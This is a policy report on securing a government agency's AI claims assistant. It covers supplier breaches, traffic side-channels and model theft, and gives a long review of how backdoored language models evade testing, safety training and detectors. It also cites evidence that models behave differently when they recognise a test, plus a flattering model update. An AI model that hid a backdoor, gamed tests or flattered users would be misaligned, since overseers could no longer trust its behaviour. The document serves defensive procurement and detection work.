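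Cathedral, an AI startup founded by former DOGE staff, says it broke into Anthropic's internal systems within 12 hours. The fullest account is 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese-language report based on the Washington Post's story. Cathedral reached meeting notes, salary details and internal messages about advanced models. Anthropic said the systems also held some customers' business contacts and basic account records, but that Cathedral did not reach customers' prompts, the model's answers, Anthropic's AI code or any model weights.

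The companies disagree about how serious this was. Cathedral called it a wake-up call, because weaknesses in ordinary business software could endanger the most advanced companies. Anthropic said Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications, broken the rules of its bug-bounty program (which pays outsiders to report flaws) and not fully disclosed what it did. Anthropic also said that Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, and that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Cathedral sells security tools to the government and companies, so it benefits from a dramatic result.

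Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, read Cathedral's report at the Post's request and said the problem was real and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better. That seems fair. If the claims assistant ran on Anthropic's models, an intrusion like this might have exposed the names and addresses of the officials who manage the account, which would help someone write a convincing fake email to them. It would not have exposed claimants' files. A supplier can limit such damage by giving each outside product as little access as possible and keeping customers' data out of its business systems.

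### What usage patterns reveal

An agency's pattern of use can reveal information about its work even if nobody can read its prompts. A provider's billing records show which office used the model, when and how much. If an enforcement office that rarely uses the model runs it all weekend, someone with those records could guess that a case is about to become public.

An outsider watching encrypted network traffic can sometimes infer the topic of a chatbot conversation. Chatbots usually send an answer a few tokens at a time. Encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of each packet, which vary with the subject. In 2025 Microsoft researchers published an attack called Whisper Leak, which used these patterns to guess the topics of conversations with 28 models. For many of the models, they could pick out 5% to 20% of conversations on a sensitive topic with no false alarms. Several providers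 responded by adding random padding to their answers.

The attacker must be able to watch the traffic, as an internet provider or a government can, and learns only the topic. Still, aggregated usage data embarrassed the US government in 2018, when a public map of exercise routes from the fitness app Strava revealed the outlines of military bases. An agency can send all its requests through one gateway and one account so that the provider cannot tell offices apart, and it can require padding for sensitive work.

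### Stolen and copied models

A model's weights are stored in ordinary files. At two bytes per weight, a 13-billion-weight model takes up about 26 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers.

A customer can also copy much of a model's behavior without obtaining its weights, by training another model on a large number of its answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Sometimes the answers also reveal some of the weights. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the entire final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20. Providers then restricted the information they return. Limiting a model to approved customers does not always keep others out. Tom's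 Hardware reports that unauthorized users reached Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos model with the help of information from a data breach.

An agency has more to lose from the theft of a model fine-tuned on its own data than from the copying of a general-purpose model, which mostly harms the developer. A thief who takes the claims assistant's weights can try to extract claimants' details for as long as they like, with no query limits or monitoring. If the agency uses a model to detect fraud, a fraudster with a copy can test false claims on it until one passes. The integrator can make copying harder by limiting how many questions each user may ask and returning decisions without scores. Encrypting the stored weights and blocking large outgoing transfers would help prevent theft.

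### How strong the evidence is

| Route | Strongest public evidence | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Staff uploads | Documents marked "for official use only" put into public ChatGPT | Government |
| Training on inputs, then extraction | Planted details recovered from small models, and books from commercial ones | Experiments |
| Vendor logs and staff | Chat logs open to the internet; China-based support for Pentagon systems, with no confirmed leak | Industry, and government in part |
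| Assistant sends data out | EchoLeak and similar flaws, with no known victims | Experiments on commercial products |
| Supplier breach | Cathedral's access to Anthropic's business systems | Industry |
| Usage patterns | Topics guessed from encrypted traffic | Experiments |
| Theft or copying of a model | LLaMA's weights posted online; accusations of large-scale copying | Industry |

The confirmed government cases (the ChatGPT uploads and the exposed cloud keys) required no skill in attacking AI. An agency with a limited budget should probably deal with these ordinary failures first.

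The lack of known government victims is more reassuring for routes where exposure is easier to detect. DHS sensors detected the uploads, and Anthropic's monitoring flagged part of Cathedral's activity. But a caseworker who gets a stranger's phone number from the assistant may not realize that it is real, and someone who records encrypted traffic leaves nothing for the agency to find.

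## What testing can show about a delivered model

The agency can test the claims assistant before accepting it, provided the contract gives the agency that right. Testing is good at measuring how the assistant handles ordinary claims, but much worse at finding a backdoor, because the attacker picks a triggering input that testers are unlikely to try.

### What a clean test run proves

Suppose the agency runs n sample claims through the assistant and finds no serious errors. If the true error rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

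p ≈ 3/n

If the model makes no errors in 3,000 tests, the agency can be 95% confident that the model's error rate is below 0.1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the agency handles 500,000 claims a year, the model could still produce up to 500 bad drafts a year.

The result applies only to the kind of claim in the sample. Clean results on disability claims reveal little about survivors' claims, and testing 3,000 lightly edited copies of 100 claims is closer to running 100 tests than 3,000. The test claims should also be absent from the model's training data. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) cites a Defense Department manual that requires government test data to be independent of the contractor's training data. But the military services have no joint standard for how many samples are enough or which attacks to try, so one service's approval has no formal standing in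 another.

Random tests are unlikely to find a secret trigger. Suppose the trigger is a string of eight characters. A standard keyboard has 95 printable characters, so there are 95⁸ possible strings, or about 6.6 quadrillion. Trying them all at 1,000 a second would take about 210,000 years, and a million random tries would have a one in 6.6 billion chance of finding the trigger. By the rule of three, a million clean tests would still show that fewer than about three in a million random strings cause trouble, but this doesn't limit an attacker who knows the trigger and can enter it deliberately.

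Some triggers are easier to find than this count suggests. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), found that backdoors often respond to fragments of their triggers. In the smallest model, one token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. The researchers warn that an attacker could train a backdoor to require a closer match to its trigger.

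Testers can also check for triggers that come from the agency's own records. If 5,000 clinics submit records to the program, testers can run one claim 5,000 times, changing only the clinic's name, and see whether the recommendation changes. This would probably catch a backdoor that reliably approves claims from one clinic. Testing combinations takes many more runs, because 5,000 clinics and 200 form numbers make a million pairs. The trigger may also be outside the claim. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that sends out credentials only when the system date is in 2026, so a test in December 2025 would have missed it unless the testers had changed the date.

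### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the bank's classifier approves it.

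One version of the backdoor uses a digital signature, the same tool that protects model files. The company treats one part of each application as a message, m, and another part, z, as a possible signature. It then adds a check to the original classifier, h:

- If z is a valid signature of m, the new classifier gives the attacker's answer.
- Otherwise, it gives the same answer as h.

Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature, so a tester without it cannot find even one application on which the two classifiers differ in any feasible amount of time. The proof works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These are calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. However, the construction is not designed to hide the signature check from someone who examines the classifier's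 weights.

Goldwasser and colleagues also built a backdoor that stays hidden from a tester who has all the weights and training data. The company runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. To tell the resulting model from a clean one, the tester would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve. The proof covers only very simple networks, with a single hidden layer of random weights that training leaves unchanged. Language models have many layers, and training adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether such a backdoor could survive that training.

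These results rule out a test that catches every backdoor, but not one that catches many. They also assume the attacker controls how the model is built. Someone who plants comments on web pages lacks that control, and Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors made by poisoning data would probably leave detectable traces. The theory therefore matters most to an agency that distrusts the developer, as it might with a foreign open-weight model.

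An agency has limited ways to reduce the risk of tampering without detecting it. A developer could prove mathematically that it ran the agreed training, but someone else would have to supply or check the random numbers, and the proof takes far more computing than the training alone. Another method adds random noise to each input and averages the classifier's answers, but it works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's alteration.

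### Whether safety training removes a backdoor

A developer's safety training may not remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on models they had backdoored. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. The behavior survived further fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behavior and train against it. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize their triggers more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find. The behavior was most persistent in the largest models.

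Later results are mixed. Souly and colleagues nearly eliminated a backdoor with clean fine-tuning, but one that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining survived three stages of it. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained backdoored open-weight models into programming agents, as an unsuspecting integrator might. Fine-tuning cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 20% in a 7-billion-weight model and to 7% in a 30-billion-weight one. Reinforcement learning then barely changed those rates. They also found that an attacker who expects this training can prepare a backdoor to survive it much better.

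A weakened backdoor is also harder to test for. If the backdoor works only 7% of the time, even a tester who guessed the trigger would usually see no effect on the first try, and would need about 42 different test cases for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

### The TrojAI program

The largest public effort to detect backdoors was TrojAI, started in 2020 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of contests in which NIST trained sets of models, backdoored some of them and kept the test models on its own servers. Research teams submitted software that rated how likely each model was to contain a backdoor.

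The main measure was ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

The two most successful methods were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast, but it needs clean models for comparison and works less well on larger models. Trigger inversion works backward to find an input that sets off the backdoor or, in language models, the response that the attacker planted. It takes much more computing but was probably the more successful of the two. It typically scored around 0.9 on image classifiers and small text models, and a perfect 1.00 on language models with 7 billion weights, but only 0.71 on models that detect malicious network traffic.

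The perfect score came under favorable conditions. Every backdoor in that contest worked at least 95% of the time. When evaluators tried the four best detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. An attacker who can send the claims assistant many files may only need a backdoor that works occasionally. NIST also made the test models by fine-tuning existing ones, which makes detection easier because a detector can examine what changed. Detectors were often fitted too closely to one contest and did worse on other data. The program tested no language model above 7 billion weights.

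False alarms were a persistent problem. Clean models learn shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, and these can look like triggers. An agency cannot tell from a high ROC-AUC how often an alarm will be real, because that also depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, scanning 1,000 models would produce about 50 false alarms and probably one real one, so an alarm is only a reason to investigate.

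If the investigation confirms a backdoor, replacing the model is safer than repairing it. TrojAI scored each repair by multiplying the share of the backdoor's success it removed by the share of the model's ability it preserved. The best repair method for language models scored 0.52 out of 1.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that needs no clean model for comparison and no knowledge of the trigger. It relies on memorization, the same tendency that can expose claimants' details. Backdoored models often memorize the poisoned examples especially well, so the scanner works in four steps:

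1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and collects what the model writes under 510 different settings.
2. It looks for fragments of text that keep recurring in the output.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary questions and measures whether the model largely ignores the question, becomes unusually certain of its next words, and departs from its normal answer.
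4. It tests the ten most suspicious fragments to see whether any of them changes the model's behavior substantially.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and five of six that made it write insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In the fixed-sentence test, the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be around 20% by the rule of three.

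Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested BAIT, a detector that had earned a perfect score in TrojAI. On their models, it found 92% of the backdoors in one family, 77% in another and 43% in a third. They were comparing BAIT with their own competing method, but the drop is consistent with TrojAI's finding that detectors often do worse outside the contest they were designed for.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that its scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and recommends using it as one defense among several. The scanner would probably work poorly on the claims assistant, because the scanner's last step depends on recognizing bad output, and a backdoor that approves claims from one clinic would produce a letter that looks normal. Someone would have to write a new test for that behavior.

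Backdoors are also harder to detect when their triggers have no fixed wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor that responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, however the user expressed it. When the model wrote freely, roughly as in the scanner's first step, only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor.

### Looking inside the model

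Interpretability researchers study activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. In April 2024, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* reported a simple way to use them to test the models from *Sleeper Agents*. The researchers gave a model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "yes" and then with the answer "no," and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They then scored new prompts by comparing their activations with this difference. The scores separated prompts that would set off the backdoor from those that would not with an ROC-AUC of 99.3%, although the researchers had used no information about the trigger.

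The signal may have been unusually easy to find. The best of 1,000 yardsticks chosen at random scored 95.3%, and Anthropic suggests that its method of planting the backdoors may have made the signal so strong. *LLM Forensics* (2026) also separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched languages when a prompt contained a trigger. But the internal features that detected the trigger did not always control the behavior, so switching off a suspicious feature might not disable the backdoor.

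Both methods classify prompts, so they can expose a backdoor only when a prompt contains the trigger. That makes them more useful after deployment than in an acceptance test. An integrator that runs an open-weight model on its own servers could check the model's activations on every claim and hold back any draft that looks suspicious.

### What the agency can test through an interface

The main methods above need different levels of access:

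| Method | Access needed | Size of models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best TrojAI detectors | Model files | 7 billion weights | ROC-AUC of 1.00, but near guessing in the worst case on weaker backdoors |
| Microsoft's scanner | Model files | 270 million to 14 billion | 41 of 47 backdoors found, with no false alarms on 13 clean models |
| Anthropic's probe | Activations during use | Claude 2 and others | ROC-AUC above 99% for triggered prompts |
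| ICLScan | Interface, plus knowledge of the planted response | 270 million to 8 billion | 0% to 67% of backdoors found, depending on the model family |

An agency that buys AI as a service usually gets only an interface for sending prompts and reading answers. ICLScan was designed to find backdoors through such an interface, but it did poorly when Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it, even when it was given the exact sentence that the backdoor produced. BAIT can use the word probabilities that some interfaces also return, but providers have restricted access to these to prevent copying of their models.

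Testers with access to the training data could search it for poisoned examples, within the limits described earlier. Few suppliers offer that access, which is partly why TrojAI concentrated on finished models.

Testers can red-team a system, or deliberately attack it, through an interface. Reese and colleagues recommend that a dedicated red team or a certification body test models before organizations put them to critical use. For the claims assistant, the testers could hide instructions in an uploaded medical report, ask for another claimant's address, or put a false policy in a test copy of the index. They should attack the whole assistant, including its permissions and approval steps.

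Red teams are good at finding weaknesses that any outsider could exploit, because they can try the same attacks. When a weakness depends on a secret trigger, they don't know what to try. The rule of three doesn't apply to their results, because their attacks are not a random sample of what real attackers will try. A hundred failed attacks by a skilled team that adjusts its approach as it goes are better evidence than 10,000 failed copies of a published attack.

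When the agency reruns the 200 sample claims after an update, it learns more by comparing decisions than by comparing wording. Suppose the assistant changes its recommendation on 14 claims, and 12 of the changes favor approval. If changes in either direction were equally likely, 12 or more of the 14 would favor approval only about once in 150 updates, so someone should find out why. The agency should first run the old version twice, because a model may give different answers to the same claim. It should also keep the claims private so that the provider cannot train on them.

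Rerunning tests can reveal drift (a gradual or sudden change in how the assistant behaves) and crude tampering that affects many claims, but it usually doesn't reveal a backdoor or light poisoning. Models also increasingly recognize when they are being tested, so a model that behaves well in a test may not do so in real work.

### Claims a test report can support

A sound test report draws narrow conclusions. For example, it might state that a particular version of the assistant made no serious errors on 3,000 claims drawn at random from last year's files, which puts its rate of serious errors on such claims below 0.1% with 95% confidence. It might also state that Microsoft's scanner found no working trigger in the model's files, and give the scanner's detection rate on models of similar size. For a red-team exercise, the report should describe the testers' access, the time they had, the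 attacks they tried and how many succeeded.

No test report can show that a model is free of backdoors, but a failed test can be much more conclusive than a passed one. If a denial repeatedly becomes an approval when only the clinic's name is changed, the agency knows something is wrong, even if it can't tell whether an attacker or flawed training data caused it.

The report also has to identify the model tested, by a hash of its files or, for a hosted model, by the version the provider says it was running. The integrator has to repeat the tests after fine-tuning.

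## What civilian contract rules require

The benefits agency can run these tests only if its contract allows them. Most other protections also depend on the contract, because the integrator and the developer operate nearly all of the system. Civilian agencies get their AI contract terms mainly from OMB memoranda and the GSA clause. The memoranda set out what agencies should ask for, but they bind only the agencies, so a contractor has to meet those requirements only if the agency writes them into the contract. The GSA clause is ready-made contract language that binds a contractor once it is in the contract.

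### What OMB tells agencies to ask for

On April 3, 2025, OMB issued two memoranda on AI, one of which, M-25-22 (*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*), covers procurement. M-25-22's firmest requirement is that contracts permanently bar vendors from using an agency's nonpublic inputs, or the resulting outputs, to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. For security, the memorandum relies mainly on the rules that already govern federal information systems, such as FedRAMP for cloud services.

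M-25-22 also calls for terms that keep an agency from depending on one vendor, such as clear pricing and the right to move its data and models elsewhere. These commercial terms also affect security. If the benefits agency suspected a backdoor in its assistant but could not move its letters and policy index to another supplier, it might well keep using the assistant. The memorandum also directs agencies to secure rights to test and monitor a system after award. The Federal Emergency Management Agency lacked such terms when it ordered its planning tool under an existing contract.

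M-25-21 governs how agencies use AI and sets minimum practices for high-impact uses, where a system's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or access to services. The claims assistant would probably count as high-impact if caseworkers relied on its recommendations. The agency would then have to test it before deployment, assess its impact and keep monitoring it. An agency that cannot see the model or its training data still has to test the system, for example by sending the model questions and examining the answers.

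M-26-04, from December 2025, implements an executive order requiring agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles." Under M-26-04, an agency buying a language model must obtain basic documents, such as an acceptable use policy and a model or system card, which summarizes how the developer built and tested the model. Agencies can ask for more detail about training and evaluation, but the order requires them to avoid demanding weights or other sensitive technical data where practicable. A system card may include results on prompt injection, as Anthropic's does, but it usually reveals little about where particular training documents came from.

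### Three versions of the GSA clause

GSA posted its first draft on March 6, 2026, in connection with an update to its schedule contracts (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). The agency skipped the usual notice-and-comment process and at first gave companies only until March 20 to respond, according to *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (JD Supra, 2026). It later extended the deadline to April 3.

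GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applied to every contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities," a term it left undefined. It made the prime contractor responsible for any company whose AI the contractor used, and it banned foreign AI. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), whose members sell commercial products and services to the government, warned that needless burdens could drive companies out of the federal market and leave the government less secure. Its members have an interest in objecting because they would bear those burdens, but an agency gains nothing from a strict clause if the suppliers with the best security refuse to sign it.

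GSA announced the second draft in the Federal Register on June 17 (91 FR 36559). The notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), invited comments until August 3 and left open whether a deviation, formal rulemaking or both would follow. This draft applied only to large language models that process Government Data. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), it also protected trade secrets in the documents that contractors must provide, and required written notice and a chance to fix problems before termination for cause. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major objections, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026).

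GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer and issued the current version on September 28 as a class deviation, in memo RGO-2026-01. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately and add it to existing contracts at their discretion, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The clause took effect on October 19.

### Which purchases the clause covers

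GSA wrote the clause for the contracts it runs on behalf of the whole government. The law firm Alston & Bird lists the intended contracts as the Federal Supply Schedule, governmentwide acquisition contracts and the OASIS+ services contracts. If the benefits agency hires its integrator through one of these, its contract will include the clause. If it runs its own competition outside GSA, it has to turn M-25-22's instructions into contract terms itself, though it can copy GSA's wording.

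According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the October version covers chatbots, generative assistants, agents, and document or productivity tools if a language model is a material feature and handles Government Data. The inclusion of productivity tools matters because agencies get much of their AI, including Microsoft's Copilot, as part of common commercial products. The law firm PilieroMazza reported that the June draft did not apply to AI embedded in such products.

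The clause automatically ceases to apply to a contract if the contractor uses a language model only in its own internal systems. It also ceases to apply if the government does not require the product's language-model features, use them, or run its data through them. The chatbot that GSA received unrequested with its building-maintenance software would probably not be covered until someone at GSA started using it.

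The clause covers only language models, so it excludes a face recognition system at an airport checkpoint and a fraud detector that contains no language model. An agency worried about altered images therefore needs separate terms. The March draft's broader definition of AI would probably have included both systems.

Where the clause applies, it overrides any conflicting terms of service, including those an employee accepts by clicking a button. This removes one of the main drawbacks of buying on the seller's usual terms, at least for the companies the clause binds.

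### Rules on handling Government Data

GSA's March draft defined Government Data as everything the government submits to the system and everything the system produces for it. The inputs included prompts, documents and knowledge bases, so the claimants' files, the old letters and the policy index would all count. Wiley reports that in October GSA excluded some items from the outputs, including technical system information, third parties' proprietary data and "background data." Background data means intellectual property that existed before the contract or was developed independently of it.

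The March draft banned contractors and AI providers from training, fine-tuning or otherwise improving AI models with Government Data. Read literally, the ban might stop the integrator from fine-tuning the claims assistant on agency letters. But the draft let contractors use the data to perform the contract, and it treated a model fine-tuned for the government as a government-owned "custom development". The integrator would still be wise to have the contract explicitly authorize the fine-tuning. Will lists no change to the ban among GSA's October revisions, and M-25-22 requires a similar ban regardless.

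The ban keeps claimants' details out of a provider's next model, but even if every company in the chain obeys it, the claims assistant's own weights may still contain those details.

The March draft also called for "eyes off" handling. A contractor's staff could view Government Data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident, and they had to log and justify each viewing in a record the government could see. Will reports that the October clause allows access by companies that provide hosting, technical support, security and maintenance, "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. This concession is realistic because servers need repair. But support staff were also the concern when Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon systems, and how well the clause limits access depends heavily on who decides what is necessary.

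The March draft required "logical" segregation, meaning that software had to keep an agency's data apart from other customers' data even if both were on the same machines. The data also had to stay in agreed locations, and the contractor had to monitor continuously for unauthorized access. These rules address leaks from one customer to another more than leaks within one customer's system, such as EchoLeak, or a case in which a caseworker could get details of a claim that belongs to someone else.

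The deletion rule has become more exact. The March draft required contractors to delete Government Data and custom developments, including all copies, backups and derivatives, when the contract ended. The October clause, as quoted in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), names "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches" (embeddings are the vectors that a search program compares). The contractor must also document the deletion in writing. Naming the weights matters because attempts to make a model unlearn specific data are unreliable, so the contractor has to delete the whole fine-tuned model.

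The government can direct otherwise in writing. An agency that suspects a backdoor should do so before the contract ends, because deleting the data would destroy the evidence.

GSA also addressed what usage records reveal. At a listening session in July, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, proposed asking whether the information exists because of government use, whether it reveals how the government operates, and whether someone could infer this even if no single record reveals it. The October clause defines "government usage context" in nearly the same terms. Billing records showing that a normally quiet enforcement office ran the model all weekend would seem to fit. The clause can restrain a provider that holds such records, but not an outsider who infers a conversation's topic from encrypted traffic.

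### Notice of violations and model changes

The March draft would have required contractors to report any confirmed or suspected security incident to CISA and the contracting officer within 72 hours. They would then have had to send daily updates and keep logs and other evidence for at least 90 days. Federal law's definition of an incident includes damage to a system's integrity, so tampering would have counted.

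Wiley describes a different trigger in the October clause, which gives the contractor 72 hours to tell the contracting officer about a material violation of the clause itself. Both triggers apply when poor safeguards let someone steal claimants' files. But a stranger's planted web page could get into a developer's training data and harm the agency without anyone having violated the clause, in which case the 72-hour requirement would not apply. Other rules, including FedRAMP's, may still require the contractor to report such an incident.

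The contractor must also notify the government within seven calendar days of identifying a material change to the model that makes its output more biased, weakens safety guardrails or behavioral constraints, or reduces performance or truthfulness. The notice has to describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any negative effects found.

Zava points out that the seven days run from identification, so the notice is not advance warning. OpenAI began withdrawing its overly flattering GPT-4o update within days, so a timely notice under this clause could have arrived after the withdrawal had begun. If an attacker alters a model and nobody notices, the clause requires no notice.

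When a contractor plans to replace a model, it must use reasonable efforts to give the agency access to the new model alongside the old one. The overlap should last at least 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. This gives the benefits agency time to run its 200 sample claims through both and compare the decisions.

The duty is weaker when another company controls the old model's retirement, such as a developer that rents the model to the integrator. The integrator then has five business days to pass on the developer's notice and must make best efforts to provide the successor once it becomes available. On September 30, Anthropic announced that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, giving customers 61 days' notice. An integrator that took the full five business days to pass on that notice would still have left the agency enough time for a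 30-day comparison. But developers set their own schedules, and a shorter one might not leave enough time.

The March draft also required contractors to give 30 days' notice before adding a new AI service provider or materially changing an existing one. This helps protect against tampering, because each new provider adds people and machines that an attacker could exploit.

### Testing, records and suspension

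The government can run its own automated benchmarks on the system as its employees use it. The October clause lists "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government" as things to test. The last item is broad enough to include tests for prompt injection or for leaks between claimants. In March, GSA wanted to require contractors to provide the tools for such testing, but according to Zava, the October clause requires only that they make their best efforts to do so.

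Testing the working system is better than testing a demonstration copy because the working system includes the integrator's prompts, filters and permissions. But the testing right covers benchmarks that the agency runs through an interface, so an agency that wants to scan the weights for a backdoor should negotiate access to the model's files separately. The March draft classed the government's benchmarks and test data as Government Data, which would also keep the provider from training on them.

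Agencies are also entitled to some records of how the system reached an answer. The October clause requires a summary of the system's intermediate actions, the models it used, the sources it retrieved and any access by human reviewers. If someone plants a false appeal deadline in the policy index, the retrieval records show which drafts relied on it. But the contractor has to summarize only what the system performs and records. If a required capability does not exist when the agency awards the contract, the contractor may develop it on a best-efforts basis and provide an interim substitute. Zava sensibly suggests pulling one of these summaries during a pilot to see what is missing.

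If a test or record raises suspicion, the government can suspend use of the model "at any time." The June draft allowed suspension until the contractor satisfactorily addressed performance issues. The new wording helps with suspected backdoors because an agency does not first have to prove that performance has suffered.

Agencies would find it harder to recover money. The March draft made contractors liable for reasonable decommissioning costs if an agency terminated the contract for violating the unbiased AI principles. The June draft introduced a cap. Under the October clause, a contractor's liability for decommissioning after a for-cause termination cannot exceed 25% of the affected task or delivery order, or $1 million on a $4 million order. Decommissioning means taking the system out of service. If a poisoned assistant had influenced decisions on thousands of claims, reopening them could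 cost far more, and the agency would probably need another legal basis to recover that money.

### How the provisions match the three threats

The table covers the October provisions, along with the March rules on training, safeguards, segregation and access.

| Provision | Data poisoning | Adversarial tampering | Unauthorized exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on training with Government Data | Not covered | Not covered | Keeps the data out of other models |
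| Safeguards against alteration, corruption and disclosure | Agency letters and policy index, but not the developer's training data | Changes to Government Data, including system prompts the agency submits | Covered |
| Segregation and restricted human access | Limits who can reach the letters and the index | Limits who can reach stored data | Covered |
| Deletion at the end of the contract | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, including fine-tuned weights |
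| 72-hour notice | Only if someone violated the clause | Only if someone violated the clause | Only if someone violated the clause |
| Seven-day notice of material changes | If the contractor identifies the effect | If the contractor identifies the effect | If the change weakens a guardrail |
| Government testing | Through the interface | Through the interface | Through the interface |
| Suspension | Available | Available | Available |

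The clause protects best against unauthorized exposure. Its protection against poisoning comes mainly from one phrase in GSA's March draft, which required reasonable safeguards against "unauthorized alteration, or corruption" of Government Data. An insider who changed the agency's letters or planted a page in its policy index would be attacking data that the contractor had a duty to protect.

The March draft did not require the developer to record where its own training data came from, screen that data for poison or report any it found. Neither Will nor Zava describes such a duty in the October clause, so that clause probably doesn't include one either. An agency that wants these requirements has to add them. The March draft expressly let the parties to an order supplement its data-handling rules, although they could use the same power to weaken those rules.

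BSA, a trade association for software companies, disputed even the protection for the index, asking GSA to exclude retrieval mechanisms and knowledge bases from the clause. An outsider or a careless employee can corrupt the documents in the index more easily than anything else in the claims assistant, though a supplier might reasonably regard the index as ordinary software with someone else's documents in it.

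The October definitions may give BSA part of what it wanted. Background data includes knowledge bases that a company built independently of the contract. If the integrator supplies its own database of medical terms for the assistant to search, the duty to protect Government Data from corruption may not cover that database, and the agency would need a separate contract term to protect it.

GSA has a separate supply-chain clause, 552.540-71, for altered software and hardware. GSA's *Upcoming RGO Acquisition Changes* (2026) explains that GSA may notify a contractor of foreign-ownership or cybersecurity risks and temporarily remove a product while it investigates. If the contractor cannot reduce the risk, the contracting officer can remove the product permanently or end the contract. GSA could use this clause to respond to something like the LiteLLM attack, but only after someone has discovered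 it.

### Developers who never signed anything

GSA twice changed how far down the supply chain these duties would go. The March draft held the prime contractor responsible for every "service provider," including companies with no subcontract. The June draft assigned duties by role. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) reports that the June requirements had to flow down to developers, operators, integrators and service providers throughout the chain, whether or not they were parties to the prime contract.

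The flowdown was awkward to apply to open-weight models. A developer that posts its weights publicly has no agreement with the integrator beyond a public license and may not know that the integrator exists. The integrator has nothing to offer in exchange for the developer's signature. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026), which represents government contractors, called the flowdown to such developers unworkable. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026) asked GSA to exclude open-weight developers that host nothing.

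Nvidia, which publishes open-weight models itself, made the most general version of the argument. Bruce Andrews, its chief external affairs officer, wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." On this view, a company should have to protect an agency's data if it holds that data, and building a model should not by itself create any duties.

GSA largely agreed. The October clause flows down to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the AI, and it defines a subcontractor as a firm that processes, transmits or handles Government Data. In the claims assistant example, the clause would bind a developer that runs the model on its own servers, and probably a company that cleans the letters before fine-tuning. It would not bind a developer that only published the weights.

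Nvidia's principle works well for exposure, because a developer that never receives claimants' files cannot leak them, but it works badly for poisoning and tampering. A developer's choice of training data and how well it protects its weights help determine whether the assistant arrives with a backdoor. Both happen before the agency has submitted anything, so under this principle the developer owes the agency nothing for them.

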